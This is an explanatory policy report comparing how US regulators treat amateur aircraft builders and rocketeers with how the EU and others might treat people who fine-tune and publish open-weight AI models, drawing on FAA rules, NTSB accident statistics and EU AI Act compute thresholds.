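# How regulators treat amateur builders of aircraft and rockets, and what would carry over to open-weight AI

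## Amateur aircraft, amateur rockets and open-weight models

An amateur-built aircraft is one that private individuals have mostly built themselves, for their own education or recreation. In the United States, it may fly without the design approval that a manufacturer needs. Amateur rocketeers build and launch uncrewed rockets, from cardboard models that a child can fly on a school field to rockets that climb past 100 kilometres. Both hobbies can kill participants and, more rarely, bystanders, but regulators allow them under lighter rules than manufacturers face.

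Open-weight AI models raise a related problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. Companies, universities and governments use such models, and so do private individuals who modify them at home and publish the results. Since the 1940s, US aviation authorities have been deciding, and revising, how much freedom private individuals should have with a powerful machine.

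Three organizations matter most for amateur aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, inspects aircraft and issues certificates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) is a private membership organization that promotes amateur building. Its volunteer technical counselors look over members' work, and its flight advisors help them plan a first flight. The NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012) reported that the EAA had nearly 170,000 members.

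### How an aircraft gets permission to fly

A company that wants to sell a light aircraft must first show the FAA, through calculations, ground tests and flight tests, that the design meets Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers such things as structural strength and low-speed handling. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate. The company must then show that its factory can build copies that match the design, and each copy gets its own airworthiness certificate. Most aircraft in US general aviation (civil flying other than airline and charter services) come from factories that work this way. The process is too slow and expensive for somebody building just one aircraft, though a company can bear it if it sells hundreds.

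The FAA does not approve amateur aircraft designs. Its *Certification and Operation of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2009) explains that writing design standards would be impractical because designers, kit makers and amateurs produce so many different configurations. The FAA instead checks who built the aircraft and whether it appears fit to fly.

Amateur builders start from an original design, published plans or a kit. Those working from plans buy wood, metal or composite cloth and make the parts themselves. Kits come with many of the parts already made, and the NTSB found that they had become the usual choice by 2012. Amateurs must do more than half of the fabrication and assembly tasks (the 51 percent rule), though they may buy the engine, propeller, wheels and instruments ready-made. The FAA will evaluate a kit if its manufacturer asks, but mainly to check whether it leaves the amateur enough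 to do, so being on the FAA's list of kits doesn't mean the aircraft has been found safe.

Construction often takes years, and the FAA is mostly uninvolved during it. The builder keeps a log with dates and photographs, because the FAA must later decide whether amateurs did most of the work. Inspectors used to visit several times, particularly before the builder closed up a wing or fuselage and hid the structure inside. The FAA's *Certification and Operation of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (1983) ended that practice. The agency wanted to spend its inspectors' time where it most affected safety, and it noted that builders had begun asking experienced people, such as EAA volunteers, to check hidden parts before covering them. The FAA now recommends such checks. The NTSB contrasted the American system with stricter foreign ones that require approval of the project beforehand or inspections during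 construction.

When the aircraft is nearly complete, the builder registers it, marks it and applies for an experimental certificate, the airworthiness certificate that lets an aircraft without an approved design fly under restrictions. The application includes a notarized statement that amateurs did the major portion of the work, and a letter proposing a programme of test flights and an area to fly them in. An inspector, usually a private person whom the FAA has authorized and who charges the builder a fee, then examines the aircraft with its panels open. If the aircraft passes, the inspector issues the certificate with operating limitations specific to that aircraft, which restrict where, how and with whom it may fly.

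The first flights make up a test period, called Phase I in the US rules. The aircraft must stay within a set area, away from dense population, and carry no passengers. This period typically lasts 25 to 40 flying hours, according to AVweb's *Getting Started with Kit Aircraft*. The builder then certifies in the aircraft's logbook that testing is complete, and Phase II begins. The owner may now fly more widely and carry passengers, though not for money. A placard in the cabin warns passengers that the aircraft is amateur-built and does not meet the federal safety regulations for standard aircraft.

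The NTSB counted nearly 33,000 amateur-built aircraft in 2012. They made up almost a tenth of the general aviation fleet but flew about 4 percent of its hours.

### Rockets, and what a launch involves

Rocketry rules classify rockets mainly by total impulse, which is a motor's average thrust multiplied by its burn time, measured in newton-seconds. A motor for a beginner's model rocket typically delivers 10 newton-seconds or less. The FAA's *Amateur Rockets* sets the limit for an amateur rocket at 889,600 newton-seconds. To count as amateur, a launch must also be suborbital, carry no people and stay below 150 kilometres. The FAA's commercial space office licenses launches beyond those limits, much as it would license a company's.

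A model rocket is a light tube of paper, wood or plastic with fins, a nose cone, a parachute and a small factory-made motor of solid propellant. Flying one requires no authorization from the FAA. Anyone flying a high-power rocket, which is an amateur rocket above the model-rocket limits, must apply for authorization from the air traffic side of the FAA, since the most obvious danger in the air is to aircraft. The application lists the rocket's dimensions, amount of propellant, expected altitude and expected landing point.

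Most high-power launches take place at club meetings on farmland or desert, with the landowner's consent and an FAA authorization that covers the day. The flier packs the parachute, loads the motor and takes the rocket to a safety officer, who checks its construction, stability and choice of motor. The rocket then goes onto a rod or rail that guides it until it is moving fast enough for the fins to keep it straight. The flier fits the igniter last and walks back, going farther for larger motors. After a check of the sky and a countdown, somebody fires the igniter electrically. The motor burns for a few seconds, the rocket coasts to its highest point, and a small charge pushes out the parachute. If the rocket doesn't launch, everybody waits at least a minute before going near it.

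Two private associations run this system. The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) covers model and high-power rockets, and the Tripoli Rocketry Association focuses on high-power ones. Both publish safety codes, test commercial motors, certify fliers and arrange insurance for launches. They have a larger role than the EAA has in aviation, because the government examines neither the rocket nor the person flying it.

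### How the two hobbies became legal

Americans were building aircraft at home long before any rule provided for it, and designers were selling plans by the late 1920s. Federal certification then developed around factory-built aircraft, and by the end of the Second World War amateurs had no regular way to get a certificate. According to Google Arts & Culture, George Bogardus, a pilot from Oregon, flew a small homebuilt aircraft called Little Gee Bee across the country to Washington, D.C., in 1947, 1949 and 1951 to persuade officials of the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), the FAA's predecessor, that amateurs could build safe and practical aircraft.

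The CAA relented in stages. According to EAA Chapter 105, a local branch of the association, an interim regulation of March 1947 let officials certificate homebuilts but gave them almost no guidance. They certificated Little Gee Bee that May on condition that Bogardus fly it for 50 hours before any cross-country trip, a requirement much like today's test period. Kitplanes' *Vintage Homebuilts the Big Three* dates the permanent category to October 1952, three months before a group of enthusiasts founded the EAA. Smithsonian Magazine's *Barnstorming the Beltway* notes that the new provision allowed people to build aircraft for their own "education and recreation", and those two purposes still define the category.

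Rocketry had a worse beginning. In the 1950s, especially after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American teenagers mixed propellants at home and packed them into metal tubes. Some lost fingers or eyes, and some died. Orville Carlisle, who ran a shoe shop in Nebraska and knew fireworks, had already designed a safer alternative in 1954, a light paper rocket with a small replaceable motor. He sent samples to G. Harry Stine, an engineer at the White Sands missile range in New Mexico who had written about the dangers of home experiments. In 1957 Stine started a company to sell model rockets and founded the association that became the NAR.

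An amateur aircraft builder must do most of the construction personally, because the exemption is meant to let people learn by building. A model rocketeer, by contrast, must leave the most dangerous part, the motor, to a manufacturer. Open-weight AI is closer to model rocketry in this respect, because the organisation that trained the original model (the base-model developer) supplies nearly all of its capability and the amateur adapts it. Unlike a rocket motor, however, the model can be used repeatedly.

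### Who modifies open-weight models, and how

Training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of specialised processors and a great deal of money. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data, costs far less, and a single good graphics card can be enough for a small model. A hobbyist might fine-tune a model to write in a certain style, handle a neglected language or play a character. People also merge two models, or compress one by storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can change the model but not rebuild it.

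People find, share and download models on websites called model hubs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the main one worldwide since 2019. Once downloaded, a model runs without further contact with the hub or the developer. The hardware it needs depends on its size. Half of all downloads from Hugging Face are of models with about 400 million weights or fewer, which at two bytes per weight take up less than a gigabyte and run on an ordinary laptop. The largest open models have a trillion weights or more. Hardly anyone owns a machine that can hold them, but anyone with a credit card can rent one by the hour.

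AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several practical advantages of open-weight models: data can stay on the user's machine, the user can adapt the model to a particular task, and no provider can change or withdraw it later. Some safety research is also impossible without access to the weights. But anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards (the training or filters meant to stop it from giving harmful help) at little cost, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened safeguards while fine-tuning for some other purpose, in ways that standard tests often missed.

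In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than two million public models. Neither number measures amateur activity alone, because the users include people who only download, and almost a third of Fortune 500 companies have verified accounts. The share of downloads that goes to models from independent or unaffiliated developers is a better sign of what private individuals do. It rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Much of these developers' work is compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's models.

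Developers produce new versions of open-weight models far faster than amateurs build aircraft. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research puts the number of models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, at 151,448, with 180 to 210 more arriving every day. At that pace, Qwen gains as many derivatives in six months as the United States gained amateur-built aircraft in sixty years. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular account for almost half of all downloads. A regulator that wanted to examine the models people use most could therefore start with a short list, although a rarely downloaded model may still be dangerous.

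### How far open models trail closed ones

How much harm a modifier could do depends on how capable the open models are. The most capable models have generally been closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and people can use the model only through the developer's service. AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in one field, cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Overall, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

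A few months can still make a large difference in skill when the leading models are improving quickly. Later in July, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model whose weights were about to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps on the same simulated network, while the best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

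Other measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. Its October estimate for cyber skills alone was six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On 3 December, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model was 93 days behind on a general index and the best American open model was 177 days behind. These comparisons use closed models that the public can buy. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the real lag is longer.

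Any rule for amateurs that rests on what open models can do today will therefore meet considerably stronger ones within a year.

### The question to ask of each rule

Each aviation or rocketry rule works because of some fact about the physical machines it was made for or the people who fly them. Before applying a rule to AI, we have to identify that fact and check whether it also holds for open models.

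The FAA's final inspection depends on there being one aircraft, in one place, that cannot lawfully take off until the inspector has signed. By default, a fine-tuned model faces no such check. Its maker can run it as soon as training ends, and anyone can copy it as soon as it is online. A hub that hosts models could add a similar check by examining files before it serves them, but this would miss models that people keep at home or pass on privately.

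## Who counts as an amateur

The US definition of an amateur builder depends on why people build an aircraft and how much of the work they do. Under section 21.191(g) of the federal aviation regulations, private people must have "fabricated and assembled" the major portion of the aircraft, and they must have taken on the project "solely for their own education or recreation". The aircraft's weight, speed and power don't matter, and neither does the builder's skill. A professional aircraft engineer who builds an aeroplane at home for pleasure therefore counts as an amateur. Someone who builds one to sell at a profit does not, even if they are a novice. A separate operating rule bans carrying people or property for hire, and it applies to whoever owns the aircraft, including later buyers.

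### Counting the work

The 51 percent rule defines the major portion of the fabrication and assembly as at least 51 percent. The FAA defines fabrication as work that brings a material or part closer to its finished state, such as cutting, bending, drilling, gluing or welding. The percentage excludes ready-made parts such as engines. It also excludes painting, upholstery and avionics, so a builder can pay professionals to do all three and still qualify.

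In the FAA's example, a kit's manufacturer has already done 40 percent of the counted tasks. The amateur must do more than 50 percent, so hired helpers must do less than 10 percent. If a kit arrives 49 percent complete, the amateur must do the remaining 51 percent without hired help. Paid teachers may only demonstrate a task, and the builder must then perform it to get credit.

The FAA's National Kit Evaluation Team does this calculation in advance for manufacturers who ask. Two members study the drawings, parts lists and building instructions, then normally visit the manufacturer, who must show them a complete kit as customers will receive it. They record on a checklist which tasks the manufacturer has done and which remain for the builder, and the FAA publishes the completed checklist for kits that pass. The FAA's instructions to the team (2022) exclude airworthiness from the evaluation,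 so a kit with a poorly designed wing could pass.

A kit can also fail to qualify as amateur-built because too much of it is ready-made. According to the FAA's *Amateur-Built Aircraft Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2008), the agency refused amateur-built status to a Pitts biplane kit around 1970 because the wing ribs and welded fuselage came prefabricated.

### Groups, buyers and rebuilt factory aircraft

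Several amateurs can share the 51 percent. Friends can build an aircraft together, or one amateur can sell an unfinished project to another, and the FAA adds up their work. But the last builder has to prove all of it. The EAA's *FAA 51% Rule* warns members not to buy a project without a builder's log, and advises them to collect the logs, photographs and bills of sale from every earlier builder.

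A homebuilt aircraft still counts as amateur-built after it is sold, even if the new owner built none of it. The enthusiasts who proposed the category in 1947 wanted a stricter rule, under which a new owner would have had to apply for a certificate as though he had built the aircraft himself. The buyer lacks one privilege, the repairman certificate, which the FAA reserves for the primary builder and which lets that person judge whether the aircraft is in a safe condition. The law thus treats the builder's knowledge as useful for maintenance but doesn't require it for flying, although the NTSB has been concerned about accidents among second owners.

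Rebuilding a factory aircraft doesn't count as amateur building, however many hours the owner puts in. The FAA gives no credit for repairing or altering an aircraft that already has a type certificate, and refers the owner to the ordinary rules on maintenance and alteration. Since 1952, policy has barred anyone from using the amateur category to avoid getting approval for a major alteration.

### The dispute over paid builders

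By 2006 the FAA thought that many supposed amateurs were really customers. Kits had become faster and more complicated, and some had composite structures that an ordinary builder could not make at home. Companies had started offering builders help, and some built most of the aircraft. The buyer still signed the required statement of amateur work. The form had no question about paid help, so the FAA often couldn't tell whether the statement was true.

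The FAA set up a committee of officials, kit makers, owners of assistance centres and associations. Its members agreed that many builders bought too much help, and that the FAA should refer clear cases of deliberate falsification for prosecution. They could not agree on how to credit the work. Most industry members favoured a method that let the manufacturer and the amateur both take full credit for the same task. In the FAA's extreme example, an amateur who only sanded the rough edges of a composite fuselage got as much credit as the company that made it. The FAA wanted to credit each task only once, to whoever had really done it, but industry members worried about the cost to their businesses.

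Some of them also proposed dropping the labour test for a new class of "custom built aircraft", which would meet industry safety standards no matter who built them. The FAA's members discouraged any new regulation without a clear safety case and a cost-benefit analysis.

In July 2008 the FAA proposed a minimum for each kind of work, for example 20 percent fabrication and 20 percent assembly, which would have stopped people from reaching 51 percent mainly by bolting finished parts together. That November it told the committee that it would not reconsider. But the final circular, issued in September 2009, defines the major portion as a single total of fabrication and assembly, with no separate minimum for either. The lasting change is that builders must now state how much commercial help they used and who provided it. Builders are still expected to do some fabrication. The EAA advises kit builders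 that they must satisfy the inspector that the work "was not merely an assembly operation".

### Modifying, publishing and running a model

"Amateur" is harder to define for AI because a person who fine-tunes an open-weight model can then do three quite different things with it.

A person who modifies a model can keep it for private use. They may still harm others, for instance by using it to write malware or make fake sexual images of a neighbour, but the harm comes from one person's actions.

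Publishing the modified weights exposes far more people to risk. Strangers can change the model again and use it for purposes the modifier never considered. Like the base-model developer, the modifier can't recall copies once they are released. A homebuilder who sells an aircraft hands one machine to one buyer. Publishing aircraft plans is more like publishing weights, but each reader must still spend years building the aircraft.

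The modifier can also run the model for others, as a chatbot or a paid service, which is the nearest equivalent to carrying passengers. Users never hold the weights, so the modifier can filter their requests, keep records and switch the service off.

Aviation's ban on carrying passengers for pay limits how many people fly in amateur-built aircraft, because few people give strangers free flights. A ban on charging for AI models would do much less to limit how many people use amateurs' models, since hobbyists already give most of them away. Someone who modifies open-weight models without pay can reach more people than a small company does.

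### When EU law makes a modifier a provider

The EU's AI Act has no category for amateurs. It puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, placing a model on the market includes offering it for download and running it as an online service. The Act therefore treats the two alike, though only the online service can be withdrawn after release. The Act generally doesn't cover purely private use.

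As a guide, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission had first proposed a lower figure, but its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the smaller models used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think representative of what the law should cover. The amount of training therefore helps determine who is regulated, as "education or recreation" does in aviation.

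Under the same guidelines, published in July 2025, somebody who modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Suppose a company trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so the original run took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Somebody who modified that model would become a provider if the modification took more than 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

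A hobbyist who fine-tunes that model on 100 million tokens uses 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. On a graphics card that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second, this would take about 13 hours, and reaching the threshold would take 76 years.

Modifiers who cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute may use a fixed threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this threshold as a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for those the law classes as posing systemic risk.

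Modifiers who cross the threshold have to document only their own changes and new training data. If they release the new model free of charge under a free and open-source licence, they are exempt from most of the paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too, so its modifier must also assess and reduce those risks.

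The guidelines do not say who must keep the documentation accurate after a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, but modifiers have no duty to tell that provider about their changes. A company can require such reports in a commercial contract, but the developer of an open model may lose its open-source exemptions if it adds restrictions to the licence. It is also unclear whether several small modifications by the same person are counted together. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal study, lists fine-tuning among the loopholes that could let people avoid regulation.

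The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU Council gave final approval in June 2026, delayed some of the Act's requirements and simplified others for smaller organisations. It also widened restrictions on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (November 2026). The one-third figure, which artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave in August 2026, comes from the guidelines, not the Act. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission can revise them without new legislation.

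### Two proposals for reaching smaller modifications

The Commission itself calls computation an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and it is a particularly poor proxy when a model is modified. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research by Davidson and colleagues on ways of improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A computation threshold would also miss the small amounts of fine-tuning that can remove safeguards.

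Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep the one-third threshold and add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. The modifier would use engineers' methods for finding product faults to work out how the changed model could fail and whom that could hurt. Modifiers would count as providers if they crossed the compute threshold or created a major new risk, unless extensive evidence showed otherwise. Fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data would normally pass the scan, but even a short run on hate speech would fail. In one of their examples, a company trains a model on news reports, and the model then generates a false accusation that a law professor committed a crime. They argue that a scan would have revealed the danger, because the reports contained personal data about accusations.

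This catches foreseeable harm with reasonable effort, but it is less effective against unforeseen harm. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and someone who only examines harmless-looking training data may miss such changes. Finding them requires testing the finished model, which is the burden Hacker and Holweg hoped to spare small modifiers.

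Williams and colleagues consider whether modifiers should have any legal duties. In favour, they argue that a regulator could act directly against a dangerous modification, which it cannot do if the rules cover only base-model developers. Well-meaning modifiers would know their legal obligations, and even simple registration would let regulators see who was doing what. Against this, modifiers are numerous and varied, compliance costs fall hardest on small ones, and a regulator would struggle to check them all. Many modifiers also lack the information to recognise a risk they have created.

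Putting every duty on the base-model developer avoids those problems but works badly for open weights. Once customers have downloaded the weights, the developer can't watch how they fine-tune the model or cut them off, as it could if they were fine-tuning on the developer's servers.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and requiring base-model developers to consider likely modifications. They also sketch a narrow rule for people who modify models, in case those measures prove insufficient. It would apply only to models that the law already regulates, and only to people who had knowingly and significantly weakened safeguards or had other reason to think they had created an unacceptable risk. Those people would have to register and show either that the risk had not risen too far or that they had brought it under control. The rule would exempt a hobbyist who trained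 a small model to write poetry but cover someone who deliberately removed a powerful model's safeguards, even if that took only ten minutes. Regulators would still have to find the people it covered.

### Whether share of work measures danger

The American aircraft rules give lighter treatment to a builder who does more than half of the work, while the European AI rules put extra duties on a model modifier who does more than a third. Neither share measures danger directly. A professionally made wing may well be safer than an amateur's, yet it counts against the builder. The committee of 2006 to 2008 objected to hired builders because their customers were not amateurs, but it did not show that the aircraft they built crashed more often.

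The 51 percent rule is still useful in aviation for other reasons. It stops manufacturers from selling finished aircraft without a type certificate by calling their customers amateurs. It also limits the number of amateur-built aircraft, because each one takes hundreds or thousands of hours to build, and it means at least one person knows how the aircraft fits together. Fine-tuning provides none of these benefits, because the work may take only an evening, copies cost almost nothing, and the modifier usually knows less about the model than the company that trained it.

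A share of computation can reasonably help decide who counts as a model's maker, and so who should document it. But aviation's treatment of altered factory aircraft is a better guide to which modifications need checking. Williams and colleagues describe how aviation authorities ask what a change does to the whole aircraft, including its weight, balance, strength and reliability. Minor changes need little scrutiny. For a major change, the modifier must test the effects and obtain a supplemental type certificate, and a fundamental redesign may need a completely new approval. Regulators may therefore look closely at even a small part if it affects how the aircraft flies.

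That system depends on having an approved original to compare the altered aircraft with. Open-weight models have no type certificate, though the base-model developer's safety tests could partly substitute for one if the developer published them in enough detail for others to repeat. Even then, someone who merges two models would have no single original to compare the result with.

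## What the accident record shows

Amateur-built aircraft crash more often than comparable factory-built ones, and a larger share of their crashes are fatal. American estimates of the difference range from 12 percent more accidents to about four times as many fatal accidents. Much of that range comes from differences in how people measure the amount of flying, and anyone calculating an accident rate for open-weight AI models would face the same difficulty.

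### How the NTSB made its comparison

In 2010 the head of the FAA, Randy Babbitt, told an audience of pilots that amateur-built aircraft made up 10 percent of the general aviation fleet but had 27 percent of the accidents. The NTSB's 2012 study gave lower figures for 2011, with amateur-built aircraft accounting for 15 percent of all accidents and 21 percent of fatal ones. The agency had started the study because of concern about the safety record and the lack of a definitive analysis.

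The study compared amateur-built aircraft with other aircraft using accident records and flying hours for 2001 to 2010. Those records did not reliably show who had built an aircraft, who was flying it or whether it was still in its test period, so investigators collected extra information on every amateur-built accident of 2011. To learn about the wider population of builders and owners, the NTSB drew on 4,923 usable responses to a survey the EAA ran that summer. NTSB staff also talked to FAA officials, EAA members, kit manufacturers and owners' clubs.

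The NTSB compared amateur-built aircraft with single-engine piston aeroplanes, piston helicopters, balloons and gliders that were not amateur-built. It included only the comparison group's personal and business flights, because amateur-built aircraft are not allowed to fly for hire. It thought this method probably overstated the comparison group's accident rate, and so understated the extra risk of amateur-built aircraft.

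Before calculating accident rates, the NTSB had to establish which of the crashed aircraft were amateur-built. Its database had a yes-or-no field marked "homebuilt", and investigators had often entered "yes" for other kinds of experimental aircraft. Staff checked the entries against FAA files, removed 324 aircraft from the amateur-built list and added 46. The corrections lowered the rates slightly.

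### Counting by hours or by aircraft

The FAA estimates flying hours from a voluntary annual survey of aircraft owners. For 2010 it estimated 0.9 million hours for amateur-built aircraft and 7.7 million for the comparison group. Based on those estimates, amateur-built aircraft had 5.27 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 3.4 times the comparison group's rate of 1.56.

The NTSB also divided the same accidents by the number of active aircraft, which gave 2.26 fatal accidents per 1,000 amateur-built aircraft and 0.91 per 1,000 in the comparison group. This ratio of 2.5 is lower than the 3.4 per flight hour because amateur-built aircraft fly less. The rates imply that they averaged about 43 hours each in 2010, against 58 for comparison aircraft.

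Both ratios are correct. A person deciding whether to fly needs the risk per hour, while a regulator estimating how many deaths a growing fleet will cause each year needs the risk per aircraft. Over the whole decade, the fatal accident rate per hour averaged about four times the comparison group's, and the rate for all accidents was 2.5 to 3 times as high.

Even the number of aircraft depends on how they are counted. The NTSB put the amateur-built fleet at nearly 33,000, but the FAA's survey estimated that only 21,300 were active in 2010. Using the larger number would make the calculated fatal accident rate about a third lower.

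### Ron Wanttaja's lower estimates

Ron Wanttaja, a retired spacecraft engineer who flies a homebuilt aeroplane, has analysed homebuilt accidents for many years and reached lower figures. In Kitplanes' *Homebuilt Aircraft Safety 1998-2008*, which uses data only up to 2006, he divided the number of accidents by the number of registered aircraft. Each year 0.87 percent of homebuilts had an accident, against 0.61 percent of all US-registered aircraft. When he left out homebuilts with less than 40 flight hours, to roughly exclude the test period, the rate fell to 0.71 percent.

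Registers include aircraft that owners have abandoned or scrapped, so both of Wanttaja's rates are too low. He assumed that this affected homebuilts and other aircraft about equally. His comparison fleet covers every kind of US aircraft, while the NTSB compared homebuilts with similar aircraft on similar flights.

Wanttaja used a closer comparison in Kitplanes' *Homebuilt Accidents*, which covers 1998 to 2015. He compared 26,315 fixed-wing homebuilts with 26,445 factory-built Cessnas, made up of the simple 172 and the faster, more complex 210. He left out accidents caused by pilots' mistakes during lessons with an instructor. The Cessnas had about 165 accidents a year, and the homebuilts had about 20 more, or 12 percent.

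Wanttaja admits that the match is poor. Few of the Cessnas have a tailwheel, which makes an aeroplane harder to handle on the ground, and most are much older than the homebuilts. The calculation also doesn't account for how much each group flies. If the average Cessna flew twice as many hours as the average homebuilt, the homebuilts' accident rate per hour would be 124 percent higher, not 12 percent. Wanttaja says the homebuilt rate could be 12 percent, 45 percent or 200 to 300 percent above that of general aviation, depending on the assumptions.

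| Source and period | What the rate measures | Amateur-built | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, 2010 | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 5.27 | 1.56 | 3.4 |
| NTSB, 2010 | All accidents per 100,000 hours | 21.17 | 9.49 | 2.2 |
| NTSB, 2010 | Fatal accidents per 1,000 active aircraft | 2.26 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| NTSB, 2010 | All accidents per 1,000 active aircraft | 9.07 | 5.54 | 1.6 |
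| Kitplanes, 1998–2006 | All accidents per 1,000 registered aircraft, per year | 8.7 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Kitplanes, 1998–2006 | The same, without homebuilts under 40 hours | 7.1 | 6.1 | 1.2 |

Wanttaja and the NTSB get similar ratios, 1.4 and 1.6, when both count all accidents per aircraft. The NTSB's higher figures come from counting only fatal accidents or dividing by hours flown. The hourly figures are the better guide to how dangerous amateur-built aircraft are to fly, even though the hours come from a voluntary survey.

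### The first flight and the first hundred hours

Accidents in amateur-built aircraft tend to happen early in the aircraft's life. Of the 1,622 amateur-built aircraft in accidents between 2001 and 2010 whose flight hours the NTSB knew, 152 (9 percent) had flown for less than 10 hours. In the comparison group, 18 of 6,450 (0.3 percent) had flown that little. The shares with less than 100 hours were 34 percent for amateur-built aircraft and 3 percent for the comparison group.

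The age of the factory-built fleet explains part of this contrast. Only 15 percent of the comparison aircraft that crashed had flown less than 1,000 hours, and an aircraft built in the 1970s can't have an accident in its first ten hours now because it flew those hours long ago. Measuring the danger of a first flight requires the total number of first flights as well as the number that ended in an accident.

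Wanttaja calculated from changes in the aircraft register that about 11,700 new homebuilts first flew between 1998 and 2006. He found 90 accidents in which the aircraft was on its first flight or had flown for less than two hours, or 0.77 percent of the new aircraft. Allowing for accident records that didn't give the aircraft's hours raised the figure to 0.92 percent. A first flight is therefore about as risky as a year of ordinary flying. He estimated that the average homebuilt flies about 60 hours a year, so a first flight is roughly 60 times as risky as an ordinary hour of flying.

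Builders' mistakes caused almost a quarter of the first-flight accidents, but only about 5 percent of homebuilt accidents overall. Many such mistakes evidently show up on the first flight. Wanttaja also found a second rise in accidents just after 40 hours, when most aircraft have left the test period. Owners then start making longer trips, on which they can run out of fuel or meet bad weather. Faulty maintenance also becomes more common. Wanttaja attributes this to owners who have built a new aeroplane but never learned to recognise worn parts.

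In 2011, 34 of the 224 accidents involving amateur-built aircraft happened during the test period, according to the main text of the NTSB study (its summary gives 32). Eight of the 34 were fatal, and the builder was flying in 29. The pilots had a median of 1,000 hours' flying experience, but only four hours in that model of aircraft.

### People who buy a finished aircraft

In 2011, more accidents happened on an aircraft's first flight under a new owner than on a new aircraft's first flight. The NTSB counted ten accidents on the first flights of new aircraft, two of them involving unregistered aircraft, and fourteen on first flights under new owners. Five of those fourteen were fatal, killing six people.

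One accident involved a Lancair 235, a small two-seater, in Heath, Ohio. The aircraft had flown for 1,131 hours since 1990, but its pilot, who had bought it from its builder in September 2010, had reportedly not flown it before August 2011. That month, it rolled from side to side after take-off, climbed to between 100 and 150 feet and dived into trees.

In the 2011 accidents, 125 of the 227 aircraft (55 percent) belonged to owners who had bought them used, but such owners made up only 24 percent of the people who answered the EAA survey. The NTSB did not conclude from this that buyers are at greater risk than builders, because the FAA's register doesn't show how many amateur-built aircraft belong to their builders. The survey can't reliably supply that number because people chose whether to answer it, although the NTSB mailed 22,000 postcards to registered owners to encourage them. Nobody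 knew how many aircraft changed hands in 2011 either, so the counts of 14 and ten accidents don't show which kind of first flight is more dangerous.

### What goes wrong

Between 2001 and 2010, engine failure and loss of control in flight each accounted for 23 percent of amateur-built accidents, against 14 percent each in the NTSB's comparison group. Loss of control usually means that the pilot let the aircraft get too slow for the wing to produce enough lift. It accounted for 44 percent of fatal amateur-built accidents and 30 percent of fatal accidents in the comparison group. Bad weather killed far fewer people in amateur-built aircraft, probably because fewer of them are equipped to fly in cloud.

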